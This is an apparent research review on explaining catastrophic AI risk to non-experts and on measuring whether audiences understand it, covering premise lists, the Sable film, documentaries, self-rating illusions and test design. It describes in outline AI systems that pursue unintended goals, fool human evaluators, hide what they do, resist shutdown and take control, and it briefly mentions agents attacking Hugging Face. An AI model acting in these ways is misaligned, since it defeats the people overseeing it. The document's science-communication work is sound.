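# Explaining catastrophic AI risk to non-experts: which formats people understand

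## What an AI risk explainer has to convey, and the formats in use

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Researchers, campaign groups, film-makers and governments try to explain this risk to people outside the field, in formats that include numbered arguments, diagrams, documentary films and stories with dated events.

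An explainer is any text, picture, film, talk or exercise meant to help a non-expert understand a subject. A schematic explainer, such as a diagram or a list of premises, shows only the parts and causal links that matter. A realistic explainer shows lifelike people, places or events, in pictures or in words. It is unclear which kind non-experts understand better, and we can't answer that until we know what they need to understand.

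### The causal chain

The argument that most explainers try to convey starts with AI systems that pursue goals. Besides answering questions, such a system plans, acts, and changes its plan when something gets in the way. Developers want this behavior because long tasks require it.

An explainer must next convey that an AI system can have a goal that differs from what people intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, a system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they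 moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

In a weak system such errors are a nuisance. A more capable system might be able to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and resist shutdown, and so keep pursuing the unintended goal against people's wishes. The last step is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they add, people must have deployed the system somewhere it has the access and opportunity to do harm.

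No step in this chain requires the AI to be malicious or conscious. *The Problem*, a long prose explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. A reader who comes away picturing a vengeful robot has misunderstood the argument, even if they are now worried about AI.

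The whole chain fits into four sentences. Katja Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* in 2024; AI Impacts is a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, and the ten arguments have also served as the material of a poll. Each argument consists of a few premises and some counterarguments. "Competent non-aligned agents", slightly reworded, runs:

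1. People will build AI systems that are agents, meaning that they pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals compatible with human welfare and human values.
3. Developers will build or select the systems for high competence, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AIs will therefore mostly control the future, and will direct it in ways that conflict with long-run human welfare or values.

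Three objections appear below the premises. The first is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. The second is that power takes many forms, and competence may not beat all the others. The third is that the argument seems to apply equally to corporations, which nobody counts as an existential risk. This is an almost purely schematic explainer, with no specific company, machine or year. It is also incomplete, because no premise covers deployment.

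In other arguments on the list, people lose control without any hostile act. In one, they hand most decisions to systems that decide better than they do, and in another, events move too fast for them to make meaningful choices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts passively ceding control as loss of control, along with cases where AI systems actively undermine it. An explainer that shows only an AI rebellion therefore leaves out part of the subject.

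Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe, in which the system does what its user asks. AI Impacts' "Catastrophic tools" argument is that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds. They gave five of 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations in place. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, both far short of extinction. Non-experts need to distinguish misuse from loss of control because the remedies differ. Stopping a terrorist from using a system, for example, does not correct the system's goals.

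### Why the content is hard to convey

Smaller incidents have happened, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but an explainer can't point to a past case of AI taking control on a catastrophic scale. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues contrast this with nuclear war in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). When the television film *The Day After* appeared in 1983, its audience already knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The public knows AI takeover from *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which make the idea familiar and, in the researchers' view, distort it. They add that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth. Both claims rest on general psychology, not on tests of whether people can follow an explanation of AI risk.

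Catastrophic AI risk is also hard to picture. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk*, a forum essay, calls the risk "not intuitive or easy to visualize" and offers four scenarios to help. In another forum post, *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a reader who has watched many hours of expert discussion compares the arguments to an odourless gas because he can follow them but still feels nothing. Analogies with chess programs and markets do not satisfy him, because each is superior in only one narrow domain, and he finds the leap from there to superiority in everything laughable. His complaint is more about emotion than comprehension, but in rejecting that leap he also rejects a step in the argument.

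The vocabulary makes matters worse. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade Research, told an audience of video creators that terms like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to ordinary people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). (A mesa-optimizer is, roughly, a trained system that has acquired a goal of its own.)

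An explainer also has to convey the probabilities, on which experts disagree. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these numbers with those from an audience at a Harvard event, who averaged 50.5% on a slightly different question before the event, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample. The research leadership of MIRI puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. That is compatible with the survey,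 since a 5% chance at some unspecified date is not imminent danger, but a newcomer could easily think the two contradict each other.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its extinction questions. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ*, noting that four different wordings produced similar medians in 2023, three of them at 5% and one at 10%. An explainer therefore has no agreed number to teach. A non-expert can correctly learn the argument, where critics attack it, and roughly how far apart the estimates are, but may understand all of that and still reject the conclusion.

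Finally, readers have to hold all the steps in mind together. If a reader gives each of four steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has about a 41% chance. A reader who loses track of a step cannot make that judgment, and comments on a recent video show how easily this happens. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026) announced a film in which a fictional AI called Sable eventually destroys humanity. One commenter praised the production but could not see how Sable had stopped its competitors, or why it acted as it did in the extinction section. Another suspected that the film was too technical for a general audience. Two commenters on a forum for people already interested in the subject are weak evidence about the public, but if such viewers have trouble following the film, newcomers probably will too.

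### What "realistic" can mean

People who ask for a more realistic explainer may want any of three things. The first is pictorial realism, which means lifelike pictures. The second is concreteness, which means particular cases instead of general principles, such as a named company and a named system where the premise list has "AI systems". The third is plausibility, which means a sequence of events where each step could follow from the last in the world as it is. A work can have any one of these without the others.

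*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, contains two of the possible combinations. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, every chapter opens with a parable, and the middle of the book is a near-future scenario in which a fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable. The parables are particular but openly implausible. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes one that opens with the disclaimer that "of course nothing like this ever happened". The Sable scenario is also particular, but readers are meant to believe that something like it could happen.

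The makers of the Sable film changed the book's story partly to make it more plausible. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes and gives two main reasons for them. The story had to be simple enough to fit into 40 minutes alongside the argument, and the makers wanted Sable to resemble present AI systems. The book's Sable reasons mostly in strings of numbers and works as a single mind across 200,000 processors, while the film's Sable reasons in words, like current chatbots, and runs as many separate copies. The film's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" These sources concern whether such events could happen, rather than how lifelike the film looks.

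The Sable story is a plausible sequence of events, but its details are meant to illustrate the argument, not to forecast what will happen. MIRI, where both of the book's authors work, holds that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligent AI would do seems impossible today. A viewer who remembers the engineered disease as the prediction has misunderstood the story.

Animated videos, by contrast, have unrealistic pictures but often present a serious argument. *Introducing Rational Animations* (Writer, 2021) introduced a YouTube channel meant to bring ideas about rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience. The channel has since animated a story in which humans outwit a civilisation of slower but better-equipped minds.

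The humans in that story think far faster than the aliens watching them, so they stand in for the AI. In the forum comment *electroswing's Shortform*, electroswing suggests that the channel drop its dogs and cats, because the five most viewed of eight recent videos had none in their thumbnails and the bottom three did. Those figures cover only eight videos and measure clicks rather than what viewers understood.

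The documentary *The AI Doc* (2026) combines lifelike footage of people with deliberately unrealistic images. Its makers interviewed more than 40 people on camera and used handmade drawings and stop-motion animation for the rest, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026). Scenarios with dated events, of which *AI 2027* (2025) is the best known, have no pictures in their basic form, so their realism comes entirely from specific details and the sequence of events.

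| Format | Lifelike pictures | Particular cases | Plausible sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise list ("Competent non-aligned agents") | None | No | Causal steps, no events |
| Animated video (Rational Animations) | Low | Depends on the script | Depends on the script |
| Parable (chapter openings of the 2025 book) | None | Yes | No, openly invented |
| Dated scenario in prose (*AI 2027*) | None | Yes | Yes |
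| Filmed scenario with interviews (the Sable film) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Interview documentary (*The AI Doc*) | Faces yes, other images no | Real people and their views | Not its main device |

The Sable film differs from the top row of this table in all three kinds of realism, and in length, narration and music. If viewers of the film understood more or less, comparing the two could not show which difference was responsible.

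### Audiences and aims

The public mostly comes across AI risk by accident. Some people see television items such as CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, and campaign groups now pay for collaborations to reach existing audiences. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Conversation is another format, for which Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends speaking plainly and personally and staying grounded in reality. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* warns of the fine line between conveying seriousness and sounding like someone who has read too much science fiction.

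Interested viewers have chosen the subject and will watch a 40-minute video about it or read a long essay written for laypeople, such as Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?* People who make explainers often hope to recruit from this group. The companion page to the Sable film includes further reading and job listings, and *Why I'm posting AI Safety related clips on TikTok* cites the field's "talent pipeline" as a reason for making short clips for younger people.

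Policymakers need something they can act on and defend. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for policymakers. Each section opens with a box of key information, and the report describes where experts disagree and makes no specific policy recommendations. MIRI also addresses governments, but it aims to persuade them to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

People who explain AI risk have different aims. Some want to inform. Hank Green, a science presenter who made a sponsored video with ControlAI, says he wants his viewers to meet a variety of views, and he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. Others want to alarm. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, told the creators' meeting that a video about an AI experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. He has since moved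 towards stories because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". Others want support for a policy, and Trippenbach and colleagues openly judge messages by how well they mobilise people. People who share this aim can disagree on how to achieve it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a camp that thinks cautious messages preserve access to government and industry, and contrasts it with MIRI, which expects the public to respond to a stark and unambiguous case.

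A single work often has several aims. The makers of *The AI Doc* hoped it would be both a primer and a call to action. One self-described non-technical viewer, writing in Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, found it riveting and terrifying. She listed what had frightened her: companies racing one another, the manipulation of people, uncertainty about what a superintelligence might do on its own, and what governments and militaries could do with the technology. Her list includes misuse and something close to loss of control, but it omits how a system comes to have a goal that nobody intended, which is the link between those risks and the laboratory.

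## How understanding is measured

The Upworthy review of *The AI Doc* doesn't show whether the reviewer understood how a system comes to have an unintended goal, because she was describing her fears and nobody had asked her to explain the argument. She may have missed that step, or she may have followed it and found it less frightening than the rest.

Comprehension is what a person can correctly state, infer or apply after an explainer, as scored by a test. The philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski (2009) gives a reason for this definition in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, where he argues that understanding is the ability to make correct inferences about a thing, including what would have happened if circumstances had been different. The feeling of having understood is separate, and a person can have either one without the other.

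### Questions with right answers

Recall questions test whether people remember what an explainer stated, such as the definition of loss of control. They are easy to write and mark, but they don't show whether people can use what they remember. A viewer can repeat "AI systems may pursue unintended goals" without understanding it. Multiple-choice recall questions are even weaker evidence of understanding, because people only have to recognise a familiar phrase.

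Inference questions test whether readers can infer something that follows from the explainer but is not stated in it. Suppose an explainer includes the claim that a system can only cause loss of control if people have given it the access to do harm. A reader who has connected that condition to the rest of the argument can work out that a system with a bad goal but no such access could not cause loss of control. These questions come close to measuring understanding as Ylikoski describes it. But a well-informed person may answer them correctly without having learned anything from the explainer, so researchers need to know how people would have scored before reading it.

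Transfer questions ask people to apply a principle to a case that the explainer did not contain. A reader who remembers the agent that ignored the moved coin may have learned only that example. If the same reader can spot the error in a new case, such as a hospital scheduling program, they have probably grasped the principle. However, a person who understands the principle may still fail the question because they know nothing about hospitals.

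Researchers can also ask people to explain the point in their own words. This is the best way to catch errors that nobody thought to ask about, such as a belief that the AI must first become conscious. Scoring is slow because markers need a list of the links in a full answer, and two of them should mark the same answers separately to check that they agree. For example, a team including the psychologist Jessecae Marsh scored people's explanations of everyday devices for causal complexity. Fluent writers have an advantage, and people may leave out links they understand.

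The choice of answers also affects what a test can measure. On a true/false question, someone who knows nothing will guess right half the time. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of tests of risk messages, describes a study of radon gas that instead offered five answers: true, maybe true, don't know, maybe false and false. Researchers can use these answers to distinguish people who are confidently wrong from those who have no idea, and the two groups need different explanations.

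### Why self-ratings mislead

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people how well they understood. The poll of AI Impacts' ten arguments also relied on self-reports, but studies in other subjects give good reason to distrust them.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on the "illusion of explanatory depth", their term for people's tendency to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

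*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes one way to measure understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, re-rating their understanding along the way.

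People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later estimate from two of the studies that puts the effect at d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation. Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films.

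That last contrast may matter for AI risk, although applying it to AI when the evidence is about zippers is an inference. The argument for loss of control describes a mechanism, while a film about it also has a plot. A viewer may correctly judge that they can retell the plot, and then assume that they can also explain why the AI acted as it did.

Later studies have repeated the effect and complicated it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, extended the work to young schoolchildren. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people were answering a different question from the one researchers intended. People rating their understanding of a zipper may think of what it does, and learn only later that the question was about how its parts work. When some of the study's 83 students were told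 from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings, they overestimated themselves less (d = 0.60 for the difference). "How well do you understand AI risk?" has the same ambiguity, since a person may take it to mean knowing that AI might kill everyone, rather than knowing how that could happen.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments (the plans were recorded in advance). In the first, with 240 people, average self-ratings of understanding fell from 3.99 to 3.60 for the device that people had tried to explain (d = 0.20), and from 3.99 to 3.45 for devices they had not explained. Failing to explain one device, such as a zipper, apparently makes people less confident that they understand others, such as a helicopter. A fall in self-ratings is therefore poor evidence of a gap in understanding of any particular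 subject.

The second experiment added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also dropped, from 3.56 to 3.37, about half the drop among people who had explained something. Without this comparison, the researchers would have estimated the effect of explaining at roughly twice its actual size.

### Understanding without agreement

A test that mixes comprehension with agreement would underrate a person who can state the argument for loss of control correctly but rejects it, perhaps because they think developers will solve the problem of giving systems the right goals. It would also overrate a person who accepts the conclusion because a film frightened them but cannot name a single premise.

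Researchers should test understanding by asking people what the argument is. A sceptic and a believer can both correctly answer "According to the argument, why might an AI system resist being switched off?" Asking "Will advanced AI resist being switched off?" would instead measure their opinion on a disputed question. Researchers can ask about belief separately.

Even experts could not agree on an answer key that treated conclusions about AI risk as facts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One named the belief that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly, while another named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

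Field's survey is also the main evidence on whether familiarity with the concepts is linked to worry. He emailed it to 1,090 people, and 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated how familiar they were with several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

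People who were more familiar with the term were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship). A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, though Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong. Familiarity was almost unrelated (0.09) to agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Its strongest correlation, −0.30, was with a more specific belief, that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly.

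These results do not show that teaching people the concepts would make them worry. People who already worry may read more about the subject and pick up its vocabulary. Profession could also explain the pattern. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms better and disagreed far more strongly with the claim that the risks are overstated. People with a prior interest may also have been more likely to answer the email.

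Field did not test comprehension either. Respondents who ticked "know it well" did not have to explain the term, and someone who had never heard it might still have held the idea. For example, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, although most respondents barely knew the name for the reasoning behind this.

The survey also included a small experiment, which is better suited to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person to read one of four passages: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Field measured agreement rather than comprehension, so readers may have understood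 the passages well but been unmoved by them.

### The mental models method

Experts who write a test from their own knowledge tend to overlook mistakes that no expert would make. To catch these mistakes, researchers using the mental models method find out what the audience believes before anyone writes the explainer. A mental model here is a person's mixture of facts, wrong assumptions, value judgements and uncertainty about a subject. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out the method in *Risk Communication* (2002). They say that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but do not already, and that risk messages break this rule remarkably often.

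The method has five steps, to which the following list adds hypothetical examples from AI risk:

1. Researchers draw an influence diagram, which summarises expert knowledge as a set of factors joined by arrows. For loss of control, the factors might include how developers train a system, what goal it acquires, how capable it becomes and what access people give it.
2. They hold open interviews with members of the audience. "Tell me how AI might cause serious harm" is a better opening than a question about unintended goals, which would give away part of the answer.
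3. They turn the gaps and errors from the interviews into a questionnaire for a larger sample, to find out how common each one is. A handful of interviews might turn up the belief that AI must be conscious to be dangerous, but could not show whether 5% or 60% of people hold it.
4. They draft a message that addresses the gaps that are both common and important.
5. They test the draft on people from the audience, revise it and test it again.

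The review of the method, based on searches made in 2014, found over 100 papers that used it, but only 12 that developed a message and tested it. Only five of the 12 reported assigning people to messages at random, and only four tested the message on the people it was meant for. All 12 found some benefit, most often in knowledge, but the same team usually wrote both the message and the questions. If a question covers something that only the new message contains, people who read that message will do better.

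One of the 12 studies largely avoided this problem. It compared a video about sexually transmitted diseases with a book containing the same information. Knowledge did not differ significantly between the groups, but young women who saw the control materials were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with one of these diseases. If the researchers had measured only knowledge, they would have missed this benefit, and if they had measured only behaviour, they might have assumed that the video taught more.

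No published study appears to apply all five steps of the mental models method to catastrophic AI risk, though it would be easy to miss one. Some work comes close. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt the method to emerging technologies in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how experts and the public perceive AI, and cites interviews with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts, which resemble the method's opening steps. In *RiskLens* (2026), participants drew diagrams of how they would assess the risks of an AI product, before and after using a tool that showed them past incidents. These diagrams reveal little about how people think a catastrophe might happen.

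The full method would be hard to apply to AI risk from the first step, because it assumes that the expert diagram is more accurate than the public's beliefs. That assumption is reasonable for radon, but Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Drawing a single diagram of "what experts know" would mean choosing between them. A more modest diagram could show the steps of the argument and mark where experts dispute them, but a test based on it would again measure whether people know what the argument claims.

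### A worked example

The following test and its results are invented. Researchers have two explainers about loss of control with the same content, one in Format A and one in Format B. They write four questions worth two points each, for a maximum score of 8.

| Type | Question | Answer for two points |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What does the explainer mean by "loss of control"? | AI systems operate outside anyone's control (1), and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (1) |
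| Inference | A system has a harmful goal but no access to anything outside one sealed computer. According to the argument, can it cause loss of control as things stand? | No (1), because it lacks the access and opportunity to do harm (1) |
| Transfer | A city rewards a program for reducing complaints about potholes. The program hides the complaints form. What has gone wrong? | The program did what the city rewarded (1), which was an imperfect stand-in for better roads (1) |
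| Misconception | According to the argument, must the AI hate people in order to harm them? | No (1), because harm can result from pursuing some other goal (1) |

Each yes-or-no question is worth two points, one for the answer and one for the reason, so a lucky guess gets only half marks. The test also includes a misconception question, because a viewer could do well on the other questions and still imagine the risk as a vengeful robot.

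People in both groups average 3 points before the explainer. Afterwards those who saw Format A average 5 and those who saw Format B average 4. To compare the improvements, researchers can use the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (maximum − before)

For Format A this is (5 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.4, and for Format B it is (4 − 3) / (8 − 3) = 0.2. But the viewers like Format B more, rating it 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5 for Format A. A producer who chose by ratings would pick the format that taught half as much. Real studies in other subjects have also found that people sometimes like one format more but learn more from another.

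Normalised gain is most useful when groups start from different levels. A rise from 3 to 5 and a rise from 6 to 8 are both two points, but the second group has learned everything the test could detect, for a gain of 1. The measure works poorly near the top of the scale, where a person who slips from 7 to 6 gets a gain of −1 and the formula divides by zero for anyone who starts at 8. Normalised gain also doesn't show which questions people got right, so researchers should also report the scores for each question. Format A's average of 5 would be much less reassuring if everyone who saw that format still thought the AI must hate people.

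Whether a difference of one point is large depends on how widely scores vary. The standardised effect size, d, divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of scores, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 points, then d = (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on the risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference. With d = 0.5, each group needs about 63 people. Gaviria and Corredor report needing 64 per group for d = 0.49, which is close to the formula's result. With d = 0.2, each group needs about 392 people, because an effect 2.5 times smaller requires 6.25 times as many people.

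Many trials are too small by this standard. Only 87 people in Field's survey got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.84 or larger. Field's before-and-after ratings make his comparison somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a small effect.

The example also needs a control group. People may score higher the second time because they have seen the questions before, or because they learned from the first test what to look for. A third group could take both tests and read something unrelated in between. One of the studies in the mental models review used a text about a Swiss abbey for this purpose. If that group rises from 3 to 3.5, half a point of each format's improvement did not come from the explainer. Comparing Format A with Format B shows which teaches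 better, but only if the content is the same and people are assigned to the formats at random.

Finally, researchers should test people again after some weeks or months, because a voter or an official may need the argument long after seeing the explainer. Suppose after three months the Format A group has fallen from 5 to 3.5 and the Format B group only from 4 to 3.8. The normalised gains are now 0.1 and 0.16, so Format B is ahead. Some people will not return for the later test, and those who do are probably more interested in the subject. Researchers should therefore recruit more people than the formula requires and check whether one group has lost more people than the other.

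## Why the format people prefer may not be the one they understand best

In the invented test, viewers preferred the format that taught them less. Students in two Harvard physics courses did the same in a real experiment. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared polished lectures with active classes, in which students tried to solve problems before seeing the answers. Students felt they had learned more from the lectures but scored higher after the active classes.

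### Felt learning and test scores

The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups for two consecutive class meetings. At the first meeting, on static equilibrium, one group had an active class and the other a lecture. At the second, on fluids, the groups swapped, so each of the 149 students experienced both formats. Both formats used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions for each topic. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, small groups struggled with each problem before the instructor gave them the same solution.

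After each meeting, students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test. A member of the team had written the test from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the slides. After the active class, students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations (SD) lower than after the lecture, but scored 0.46 SD higher on the test. They also had a stronger wish for all their physics classes to be taught like the lecture, so a department that chose its teaching by student ratings would have chosen the method that produced lower test scores.

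Unlike the Harvard students, medical students in Texas felt they learned more from an active session. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same design as the Harvard study with 146 second-year students. As at Harvard, students did better on the test after the active session, here by 0.27 SD. Their feeling of learning was also 0.56 SD higher, while at Harvard it was lower by the same amount. The Texas students had worked in teams during their first year, while the Harvard students had little experience of fully active classes. The Texas students also had only a minute or two to discuss each question, which left less time for frustration. Either difference might explain the result, but so might something else.

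Opinions of a format can also change as people get used to it. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall evaluations rose in the Harvard courses he and his colleagues converted to active learning. Most people will see an AI risk explainer only once, so its makers will usually hear only first reactions.

Other classroom studies have found almost every combination of student opinion and actual learning. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that students knew more after an activity-based workshop but did not rate it more highly. In *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, students in a "flipped" section, who studied the material before class, felt that they had learned more than students in a lecture section, but exam scores were equivalent. Students in the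 lecture section still believed that they were doing worse, even though they could compare their marks with the class average.

People's ratings of a format also depend on how the question is worded. *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching* describes a trial with anatomy and physiology students that tested the jigsaw method, in which students teach one another. Of those taught traditionally, 87% thought the teaching would improve their grades, compared with 42% of the jigsaw group. But the two groups did not differ when asked how the teaching had affected their understanding, and their test results did not differ significantly either. So people sometimes prefer the worse format, sometimes prefer the better one, and sometimes strongly prefer one of two that teach equally well. Ratings alone do not show which is the case.

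### The display that no physician wanted

Preference can mislead people when they choose a diagram, as well as when they choose how to teach a course. In *Influence of data display formats on physician investigators' decisions*, Elting, Martin and colleagues (1999) showed 34 physicians early results from what they described as four unrelated clinical trials. For each trial, the physicians had to decide whether to stop for an unplanned statistical analysis or enrol more patients. Each set of results appeared in a different format: a table, a pie chart, a bar graph or an icon display in which each block stood for a patient.

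All four displays showed the same data. One treatment worked for 88% of patients and the other for 62%, and the researchers counted stopping the trial as the correct decision. None of the physicians remarked on the similarity, and six volunteered that the data were so different that comparing the displays was meaningless.

| Display | Correct decisions | Physicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
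| Icons | 82% | 0 |
| Table | 68% | 21 |
| Bar graph | 56% | 8 |
| Pie chart | 56% | 5 |

(The paper's abstract gives 43% for the bar graph, but the results section gives 56%.) Eight physicians voiced considerable contempt for the icons, even though they and their colleagues had done best with that display.

The gap between icons and tables could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17), so the study does not show that the most popular display was worse than the least popular one. The evidence against bar graphs and pie charts is stronger. Thirteen physicians preferred them, even though other displays led to more correct decisions. The table's wording also mattered, since physicians who saw failure rates made the correct decision 93% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw success rates.

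The scoring also would have favored any display that made the difference look dramatic, because stopping was always correct. Elting and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether icons make people overreact to unimportant differences. Similarly, if every correct answer in a test of AI risk explainers is the alarming one, a film that simply frightens people will appear to have taught them something. The test should include questions whose correct answer is reassuring, such as the earlier one about the sealed computer.

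People sometimes prefer the format they understand best. *Visual data*, an article on presenting trial results, cites a study of 531 physicians in eight countries. The physicians best understood results that sorted patients into two categories and also considered this format the most useful.

### Why ease feels like understanding

People cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they judge it partly by how easily they took in the explanation, which psychologists call "fluency". But a skilled presenter can make an explanation easy to take in, and viewers may then mistake the presenter's understanding for their own.

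Deslauriers and colleagues think this happened in their lectures. They interviewed 17 of the students, and 15 said the active classes felt disjointed. All but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the active classes, students kept running into problems they could not solve, which showed them what they did not understand in a way that nothing in the lectures did.

The best evidence the researchers cite for this mechanism is an earlier experiment with two five-minute videos. One showed a fluent lecturer, and the other showed a lecturer who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Students who watched the second video expected to remember less, but they recalled as much as those who watched the first.

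The evidence from the Harvard classes themselves is weaker. Students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective felt they had learned more, by 0.51 SD, and once the researchers accounted for this, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treated the effectiveness question as a measure of fluency because students in interviews took it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. But a student who simply enjoyed the class might have rated both the instructor and their own learning highly.

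People who know little about a subject may rely more on how easy an explanation feels, because they have little else to go on. At Harvard, students' sense of how much they had learned matched their test scores better if they already knew more physics. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) tested people after they had watched a science explainer video. It found no significant correlation between how well people believed they understood and how much they knew in the half with the lowest knowledge scores. This may be partly a statistical effect, since scores vary less within half a sample, which weakens any correlation. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for people who make explainers about AI risk, because newcomers are the people whose judgement they most want to rely on.

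The reverse error is to take effort as a sign of failure. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (Kirk-Johnson et al., 2019) used this error to explain why learners often choose less effective ways to study. But effort doesn't always feel like failure. In an experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people who worked through their errors by answering an AI tutor's questions thought they had learned more, by 0.52 SD, than people who only received explanations. Perhaps the tutor's help made the difficulty feel productive, whereas Harvard students often worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

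None of this is a reason to make an explainer hard to follow. The students who watched the unclear lecturer recalled no more than the others. Active classes are difficult in a more useful way, because students have to produce an answer and then find out whether it was right. A video could do something similar by pausing after a question, such as whether a system with no feelings could resist being switched off, and then explaining the answer. Some viewers would find the pause annoying and rate the video lower.

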